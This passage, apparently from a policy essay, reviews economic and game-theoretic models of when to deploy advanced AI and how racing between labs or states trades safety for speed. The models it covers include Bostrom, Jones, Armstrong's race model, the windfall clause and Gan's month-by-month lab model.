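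Even without discounting, delay can do harm if other dangers continue in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs them against the danger of deploying AGI. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics together carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year (an invented figure), a year's delay would have to cut a 20 percent AI risk by about 0.08 percentage points to offset that risk. That is far less than 2.4 points, but a delay that did not reduce AI risk at all would still do net harm.

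Bostrom's 2026 paper puts a much higher price on delay because it counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as

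$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$

where *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

That calculation leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system. When Bostrom adds it, the best delay depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months with no discounting and more than two and a half years with a 3 percent discount rate. Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of a very long life after launch, while the years before launch still count. But if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the best choice at the same discount rate is to launch at once. Discounting can therefore favour either waiting or speed. Under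 the 2.4-point rule, discounting always favours speed because the rule ignores the value of the years before launch.

Bostrom already saw this divide in 2003, when he wrote that people who count only existing lives must balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age while waiting, and should give speed more weight. The two papers are compatible because they answer the question for different sets of people. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the later one, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion defends its narrow focus as one part of a more plausible moral view, without claiming that it is correct on its own.

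Jones asks how much extinction risk society should accept for faster growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which he represents with the parameter γ. When γ is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. When γ is greater than 1, wellbeing approaches an upper limit, however much people consume.

In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and adds a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. A year of life in the US is currently worth about six years of consumption, and society should keep using the AI until that figure reaches ten, the ratio of growth to risk. At γ = 1 this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. At γ = 2 the value of life rises much faster as people get richer, so society should stop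 after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society should not use the AI at all in either case.

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
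| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite consumption does. Longer lives and extinction risk are in the same units, as Jones puts it, so the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the benefit of living longer.

If AI does not extend lives, the acceptable risk in Jones's model falls towards zero as the future is given more weight, as Bostrom's 2003 argument would suggest. If AI does extend lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises to 91 percent. This contradicts Bostrom less than it seems to, because the two make different comparisons. Jones compares using AI with not using it, so a society that refuses gives up longer lives for every future generation. Bostrom compares getting the benefits early with getting them late. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model, *The AI Dilemma*, adds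 the option of a pause. After correcting an error in the code, he reported in 2025 that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

An estimate that counts all future people equally should therefore treat a delay of a few years as a very small loss and a permanent halt as a very large one. A permanent halt is a risk of having a single developer. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom worries that a dominant actor or an international body could repeatedly postpone deployment when competitors would probably have deployed. If a single developer had a 10 percent chance of never deploying, and a world without advanced AI scored close to zero, that would reduce expected value as much as adding 10 percentage points of extinction risk.

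### One ruler or a ten-way split

The last choice is how value depends on the share of the world's resources controlled by actors with good values. Suppose there are ten actors, each with an independent 10 percent chance of having good values. Either a randomly chosen actor ends up ruling everything, or all ten get equal shares. Resources controlled by actors without good values produce nothing of value, and the actors do not trade. All these assumptions are invented.

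In both cases, the expected share in good hands is 10 percent. With a single ruler, the share is either 0 or 100 percent, while with the split it is usually 0, 10 or 20 percent. The ranking of the two cases then depends on the value *v* assigned to each share *s*.

| Value of a share *s* in good hands | One random ruler | Ten-way split |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, *v* = *s* | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Square root, *v* = √*s* | 0.10 | 0.25 |
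| Square, *v* = *s*² | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| All the value if any share is good, otherwise none | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| All the value if at least half is good, otherwise none | 0.10 | 0.0016 |

On a proportional scale, a second galaxy of good lives is worth as much as the first. People who add up wellbeing across all lives usually hold something like this view, which implies that dividing power neither helps nor harms.

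On a square-root scale, the first resources matter most. One good actor with a tenth of the world achieves about 32 percent of the possible value. This scale suits someone who mainly wants at least one flourishing civilisation to exist, or who values variety and thinks the thousandth version of a good society adds little. In its extreme form, any good share is enough, so the split fails only if all ten actors are bad, which happens 35 percent of the time.

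If value is the square of the share of the world, a tenth of the world yields a hundredth of the value, and half yields a quarter. This would make sense if the best things needed most of the world to work together, or if a large region of injustice spoiled what was good elsewhere. A person with this view should prefer the gamble on one ruler, despite its 90 percent chance of achieving nothing.

Many people hold a mixture of these views. Bostrom allowed in 2003 that part of the good might be diversity, which becomes harder to increase as a population grows, while another part keeps growing with scale. If half the value is proportional and half follows the square root, the split gives 0.17, which is still better than one ruler. Even if value has a ceiling, a good outcome may be hard to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill examined both bounded and unbounded moral views and found it surprisingly difficult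 to construct a plausible one on which a wide range of futures would be near-best.

Harm from bad actors lowers the total value of both arrangements but doesn't necessarily change their ranking. If bad actors do harm worth 0.02 for each tenth of the world they control, both arrangements lose 0.18 on average, because bad actors are expected to control nine tenths of the world in either case. The harm can cancel the split's advantage or disadvantage only if it also grows unevenly with the share they control.

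The actors' independence matters more. Actors who learned their values from the same culture, or relied on the same AI advisers, might all turn out alike, just as AI projects that share a flawed method might. In the extreme case, the ten-way split gives 0.10 in every row of the table, the same as a single ruler.

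## A one-shot model of safety traded for speed

Estimating the cost of competition requires a figure for how much rivalry adds to the probability of catastrophe. The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues produces one from the number of teams, two other parameters, and what the teams know about one another. In this one-shot model, each team chooses its level of safety once and then the race is over, unlike in models where danger builds up month by month.

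### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

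The parameter μ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can catch up with the strongest by giving up a tenth of full safety. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution closes only a tenth of the gap between them.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity depends on the stakes as well as on how the rivals feel about each other. They presume that the US would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain rather than Germany. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to take much risk to get a slightly better fighter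 jet first. If the dominance doctrine is right and the winner of the AI race takes everything, enmity could be close to 1 even between companies that get on well.

### The equilibrium when nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Since the teams have no information to tell them apart, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

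Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning instead of losing gains it *es*. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore ε*es*/μ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the two are equal:

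$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams choose full safety whenever μ is at least *en*. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and a team that loses suffers no harm from the precautions it skipped.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. These values are illustrative, as nobody has measured μ or *e*.

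### When teams know their capabilities

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses

$s = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$

up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they are likely to win anyway. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own lack of precautions and can cut them almost for free. That puts pressure on slightly stronger teams, which cut their safety too, and so on up the range.

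If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the top two teams. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, which is just low enough to deter the runner-up from overtaking. For example, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

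If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, the leader's average safety equals this average gap. The table shows the risk of disaster at μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
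|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity removes the entire risk when two teams have no information, but lowers it by only 16 percentage points when five teams know every team's capabilities. Whether the model shows competition to be deadly or harmless depends mostly on the value chosen for enmity.

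In this model, the risk of disaster is never higher when teams know nothing about capability than when they know their own or everyone's, but which of the other two cases is safer varies. At low enmity and low μ, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that is far enough ahead can see that it has no reason to cut safety. In the table, two teams with enmity of 0.5 differ in capability by more than 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the leader then chooses full safety. If each knew only its own capability, even the strongest possible team would choose a safety level of only 0.67.

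When skill matters more, making all capabilities public becomes more dangerous than letting each team know only its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak, which is rare when capabilities range widely. When all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks if the top two teams are close in capability. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 10, the risk is about 1 percent if each team knows only its own capability and about 10 percent if both know everything.

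The same reasoning explains why extra teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private. The more teams there are, the less likely it is that all of them are weak. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. But at this enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already about 5 percent. When μ is lower and the race is more dangerous, extra teams still raise the risk.

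### A lone team takes no risk

A team without rivals wins whatever it does. Its expected payoff is simply *s*, so it chooses full safety and its risk is zero. (Putting *n* = 1 into the formula can give a different answer, but the formula assumes there is a rival to overtake.)

In this model, competition causes all of the risk. If successful AI is worth 1 to the world whoever builds it, the cost of competition equals the probability of disaster, which is 0.5 for two teams and 0.8 for five in the no-information case with full enmity. This cost can never be negative, because the model has no narrow control and no other way for a lone developer to do harm.

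These results assume that any team can be fully safe if it goes slowly enough. Suppose instead that 30 percent of projects (an invented figure) fail disastrously however careful they are. This reduces every payoff by the same proportion, so the teams' choices don't change. A lone team now succeeds with probability 0.7, and a race between two teams succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The cost of competition falls from 0.5 to 0.35, even though the race is more dangerous than before. Estimating the cost of competition with this model therefore requires a separate estimate of how safe a real lone developer would be.

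In the 2016 journal version of the paper, Armstrong and colleagues said its practical lessons depended on whether the results held in more realistic models. Several later models have tested this by changing one or more of the assumptions.

### Sharing the winner's gains

Since enmity matters so much, one response is to make losing less painful. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which developers promise to give a large share of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Every firm places the same value on the donation, 1 − *d*, where *d* is 0 if the firm likes the chosen causes as much as its own profits and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as disaster.

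The donated part is worth the same to a firm whether it wins or loses, so the firms compete only for the rest. The effect on their behaviour is the same as multiplying enmity by

$\frac{1 - \tau}{1 - \tau d}$

If firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.4, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. In the race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1, this cuts the risk from 67 to 49 percent. If firms pledge the whole prize, effective enmity is zero and they choose full safety.

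Bova and colleagues find that firms would often benefit from joining. In their main example, with two firms, μ = 2 and enmity of 0.5, both firms gain from a full pledge if *d* is at most about 0.4. Firms are willing to give up more when the race is more dangerous. With μ = 1 and full enmity, each firm expects a payoff of one sixth without a clause, because it wins half the time and then succeeds a third of the time. It would accept a full pledge unless it considered the donations more than 83 percent as bad as disaster.

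The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which prevents firms from waiting for others to commit. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead. A harder problem is that the winner may be powerful enough after the race to ignore its promise. The model also assumes that the prize can be divided and given away, which is plausible for profits but much less so for a military advantage. The clause therefore suits companies better than rival states.

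### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the other side a chance. In their race between two states, if state *i* has a score of $k_i$ and its rival a score of $k_j$, the probability that state *i* wins is

$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$

In the formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The parameter *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a better score wins. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2 in score, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 percent if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model.

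Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state gains little from cutting corners when chance mostly decides the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues think luck came to matter less during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US could forecast the remaining work accurately, and it spent far more money on speed.

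Luck also affects whether secrecy is safer. In one of their examples, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because weak states can see that they are beaten. Even in a decisive race, the argument for secrecy can be weak. With the same μ and enmity but no luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private.

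The authors illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving that it had them, and the US believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The missile race fits the model, but it is not an independent test, because the authors chose their historical cases to illustrate the model.

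Their other change matters more for AI. In the original model only the winner can cause a disaster, but real developers may run dangerous systems long before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. With no information, no luck, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both states' safety halves to 0.25 when they are weighted equally, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent.

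### When a leader waits

A team in the 2013 model can choose how safely to build AI but can't put off building it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives two states that option. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may move up a level at the end of each period. In the meantime it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level it can deploy safely. A disaster is worse for both states than losing.

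Whether the leader slows down depends partly on what it expects to happen if its rival catches up. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17 percent. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state holds back until it catches up. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait too, because it expects both sides to deploy only the weaker version if the rival catches up. The rival gains time while the leader waits, but the leader may still reach the safe level first.

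Safety research can therefore backfire. If it lowers the risk of each attempt from 18 to 16 percent, states that had been holding back start using the most powerful version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises. Larger improvements eventually reduce the total risk. All these figures are for the safest equilibrium, so states that fail to coordinate could do worse.

The two models also differ on the effect of a close race. In the 2013 model with public information, a wider gap never makes the leader less safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that holds when enmity is moderate or the trailing state has little chance of success, because the trailing state then waits unless it catches up. But if enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it risks using technology it barely understands. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster.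 In that case, the race becomes safer if the two states draw level.

An estimate based only on the number of developers does not account for this. Two evenly matched developers may be safer than a leader with one desperate rival, and a leader whose rival has no hope may be safer than either. Stafford and colleagues nevertheless advise caution about helping one side to change the gap. They suggest that it may work better to reduce enmity, which never increases the risk in their model. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution*, considers a pact in which the lagging state does not pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

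As in the earlier models, a lone developer would cause no disasters. Waiting carries no direct penalty in this model, so the developer would wait until it reached the safe level.

### When unsafe racing harms the racers

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when racing developers would be better off as a group if all of them were safe. The developers in their model copy whichever strategies have earned the most, rather than calculating an equilibrium. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one (*s* now stands for speed, not safety) but loses everything with probability *p*. Developers who finish together share the prize.

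Suppose that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work but has a 60 percent chance of a setback, and that the final prize far outweighs any profits along the way. If two developers both work safely, they share the prize, and each gets an average payoff per period that we set to 1. If one of them turns unsafe, it finishes first, wins the whole prize sooner, and gets 0.4 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.2. The safe developer gets nothing, so it does better to turn unsafe too. Each then gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, 40 percent less than if both had stayed safe.

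This conflict exists only for a range of risks. Safety is better for the group when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 in the example. Copying successful rivals leads to safety only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe development spreads although everybody would gain from preventing it. Above 0.78, the danger is enough to make developers choose safety without regulation. With five developers, the upper limit rises to 0.94, so regulation would help across a wider range of risks. If the prize is very distant, ordinary profits matter more than winning, and encouraging risk is sometimes better for the group in the model.

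The results also depend on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran simulations in which a few developers had many competitors and most had few. This made unsafe behaviour less common in almost every case and reduced the need for regulation. Arranging the developers on a regular grid, where each had the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference.

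Below a risk of 0.33, Han and colleagues conclude that unsafe development is better for social welfare, by which they mean the average payoff of the racers. At a 30 percent risk, all-round unsafe development gives each racer 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 instead of 1, because finishing 1.5 times as fast counts as 1.5 times as good. That trade may be sensible for a company that risks its own investment, but it is terrible when the risk is a catastrophe that would end the long-run future, if a few years' delay does almost no harm. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts safe competitors as well. These limits stayed the same, but that version still left out everyone outside the race.

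In this model, unlike the others, a lone developer is not safe by default. With the same payoffs, a developer without rivals would also skip its precautions to collect the prize sooner whenever the risk was below 1 − 1/*s*. Competition would add nothing to the risk in that range, because a lone developer would take the same risk.

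## Models of racing over time under a shared danger

The one-shot models leave out time. A real takeoff period would last months or years, and developers would keep learning about safety while the danger built up. Gan's 2026 model follows both processes month by month. It estimates how much faster racing labs would go than labs under a common rule, and how much danger the extra speed would add.

### How speed affects danger

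Each lab in the model splits its computing power between serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and better AI makes research faster, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

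A lab has to cut its research drastically to slow down much. If it halves the share of its computing power that goes to research, from 50 to 25 percent, it finishes after 22 months instead of 18. The delay is small because research has diminishing returns, so half the computing power still gives about 70 percent of the speed, and because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each level of capability.

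The hazard has two sources. A lab runs a risk every month it has a model in use, and a further risk each time it trains a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Both risks rise with capability and fall with safety knowledge. At the usual 5 percent share, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

A month's delay adds safety knowledge but also prolongs exposure to the danger. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is the fall in cumulative hazard from finishing one month later. At full speed, *V* is 0.083. If the cumulative hazard starts at 1.39, which means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a month's delay cuts that probability to about 73 percent.

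*V* is positive only because labs learn about safety as time passes. Without this learning, *V* would be negative at every speed, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development. With Gan's figures for learning, *V* falls as the labs slow down, because less danger is left to remove. The labs keep slowing until another month of delay is no longer worth what they lose by waiting, and that loss is very different in a race.

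### When a lab accepts a month's delay

There are *N* labs, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Otherwise, every lab keeps a business of the same value and one lab also wins a commercial prize. In the baseline there are three labs and the prize is worth three times as much as one lab's business, so the prize's share of the total value at stake, π, is one half.

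Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. The parameter κ represents how sensitive the prize is to arrival dates. At the baseline value of 0.075 a month, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of both of its two rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

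Suppose one of three level labs finishes a month later. Its whole payoff arrives later, which reduces the payoff's value by the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning also falls by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. If its business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, its expected payoff is 1 + 3/3 = 2, and the lower chance of winning reduces that by 0.017 × 3, or about 0.05, which is 2.5 percent. In total, the delay lowers the lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent. For $N$ labs, the total reduction is $r + \kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\kappa$ is 0.075 in this example and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the expected payoff, here one half.

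The lab produces only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so when it slows down alone, the hazard falls by only *V*/*N*. It accepts the delay if

$\frac{V}{N} \geq r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad \text{so} \quad V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$

With three labs, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning change. The whole reduction in hazard counts, and waiting another month is worthwhile as long as *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab therefore needs a reduction in hazard 33 times as large before it will wait another month.

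### The race and the common rule in numbers

Gan's common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that is best for the labs as a group. The last column of the table is calculated from his results by multiplying the probability of avoiding catastrophe by the discount for arriving later, so a safe arrival today would score 1.

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe | Survival × discounting |
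|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0.24 |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 0.77 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 0.79 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 0.49 |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that three racing labs would put exactly half their computing power into research. The same group judged that a system of outside safety assessments could cut the risk to about 40 percent, and Gan used that figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. The first row of the table therefore restates the inputs, and the other rows are the model's results.

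Gan also runs a lower-risk case in which full speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. The common rule cuts this to 3.8 percent. In this case, a racing lab waits another month only if *V* is at least 1.7 percent, about seven times the threshold under the common rule.

In the baseline, racing instead of following the common rule reduces the value from 0.79 to 0.24, a loss of about 70 percent. In the lower case, the race has a value of 0.75 × 0.956, or 0.72. The common rule would take about 48 months by Gan's formula and has a value of 0.85, so the loss is about 16 percent. If a few years' delay matters very little, as it does for someone who counts all future people equally, the losses on the same paths are 73 and 22 percent.

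This arithmetic covers only whether and when the future arrives, and assumes that surviving futures are equally good after a race and under a common rule. To make up for the extra danger, the race's surviving futures would have to be 3.3 times as valuable as the common rule's in the baseline, but only about 1.2 times as valuable in the lower case. When comparing a race with a single developer, someone who worries about narrow control could easily believe the 1.2 figure, but the 3.3 figure is much harder to believe unless the single developer's futures would be very poor.

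The common rule also nearly halts capability research. Computing power doubles every six months and grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, while the labs use 0.06 percent of it to advance capabilities. The full rule reduces the risk by 69 percentage points, and a government that could enforce only a one-year delay would reduce it by 28.

### The prize and the shared danger

Gan removes the two incentives to speed up, the prize and the shared danger, one at a time. If speed no longer affected who won, the labs would slow down enough to cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Taken alone, this result suggests that the prize causes nearly all of the problem.

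But the prize's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. If each lab counted all of the danger from its own research and the prize stayed as it was, the probability would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the prize after that would close the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The prize's share averages 65 percent over the two orders. In the lower case, its share is 69 percent if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 44 percent.

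The two causes of racing, the prize and each lab's neglect of part of the danger, multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. A policy that completely removed either cause would therefore greatly reduce racing, and the share of the race due to commercial rivalry can't be expressed as a single percentage.

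### Restraint by one lab, safety audits and open publication

If one lab alone cuts its research share to the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is about 27 percent of the reduction from a rule that binds all three labs. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than three times the value of one lab's business, and speed up when it is less. The baseline prize is exactly three times that value, so rivals do not respond to small changes.

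A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not last, because each lab would gain by breaking it. If one lab secretly went back to full speed at the start, it would finish 51 months before the others and, by the contest formula, be about 46 times as likely to win as any one of them.

A different weakness of safety audits like those in the White House accord is that labs can still race with the computing power they don't spend on safety. Gan tests a rule under which every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent. Racing labs respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the probability is 4 percent. Labs also race faster when discoveries make safety research more productive, which cancels between a quarter and a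 third of the benefit.

Open publication does much better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. A lab's research would bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each lab would make the same trade-off between speed and danger as under the common rule. The labs would slow to the same average research share of 0.06 percent.

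Real publication falls short of this because a lab can withhold some findings and delay publishing others, which gives it a head start for the length of the delay. Foreign rivals can read what it publishes. Gan also counts only the danger that AI escapes control, so the estimate leaves out harm from people who use the published findings to build weapons.

### One lab, two labs and more

With a single lab, the condition $V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$ reduces to $V \geq r$, the common rule's condition. A lone lab would therefore choose the same speed as three labs under a common rule, with the same 6 percent risk. This assumes that the lab acts as one body and that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. Neither assumption is certain. Forethought points out that teams within a single project might still race each other.

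Under the same assumption about total danger, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. The first rival adds 47 percentage points, the second adds 22, and the third adds only 6. Davidson's later view that two projects are better than six fits this pattern. His view that two are better than one would hold only if the second project brought a very large benefit, at least when full speed is this dangerous.

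The assumption matters because it makes each lab less dangerous whenever another one appears. Gan also tries giving every lab a fixed hazard of its own, equal to a third of the baseline total. A lone lab is then safer than three labs under a common rule, because there is only one dangerous frontier. By his formula, the lone lab would use 0.33 percent of its computing power for research and finish in 55 months. Its probability of catastrophe would be about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the three.

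When the hazard per lab is fixed, adding rivals does not always make each lab faster. A racing lab's required reduction in hazard peaks with three labs and then declines, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake as more labs join. Each lab may slow down a little, but every new lab adds its own hazard, and in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk rises with each addition.

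### Many attempts

These two assumptions about hazard correspond to two versions of the urn argument, in which each extra project is another draw from the urn. If, for illustration, each of five projects has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 percent when the projects are independent (1 − 0.9⁵) and 10 percent when they are perfectly correlated.

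The risks of real projects would be partly shared and partly independent, since the projects share training methods but differ in staff, security and care. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw ruins all five projects, and separate faults bring each project's total risk up to 10 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 28 percent, compared with 10 percent if the risks were fully shared and about 41 percent if they were fully independent.

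One developer can build many systems, so the number of attempts can exceed the number of developers. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* raises its estimate of the probability of doom from 5.25 percent to about 25 percent, partly because people will probably build a very large number of AGIs over time. Their outcomes would be highly correlated, but there would still be many chances to fail.

A single developer's advantage is that it can stop between attempts. If it builds five systems in turn, and what it learns from each halves the risk of the next (also an invented figure), the risks are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent, less than half that of five independent projects running at the same time. If it learns nothing between attempts, the chance is the same as for the five projects.

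### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power. A merger or a break-up would instead divide roughly the same resources differently. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines this case. Firms in its model spend scarce resources on speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, or on safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows them down. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

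Firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, says they don't drop out because a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it was competing, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

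Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. Extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on precautions as well as on speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry that has already consolidated. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

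Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about voluntary restraint. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can benefit. In Gan's model this happens only when the prize is large enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project could help by entering the race, since it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. An additional developer would then lower the risk, provided it cared more about safety than about winning.

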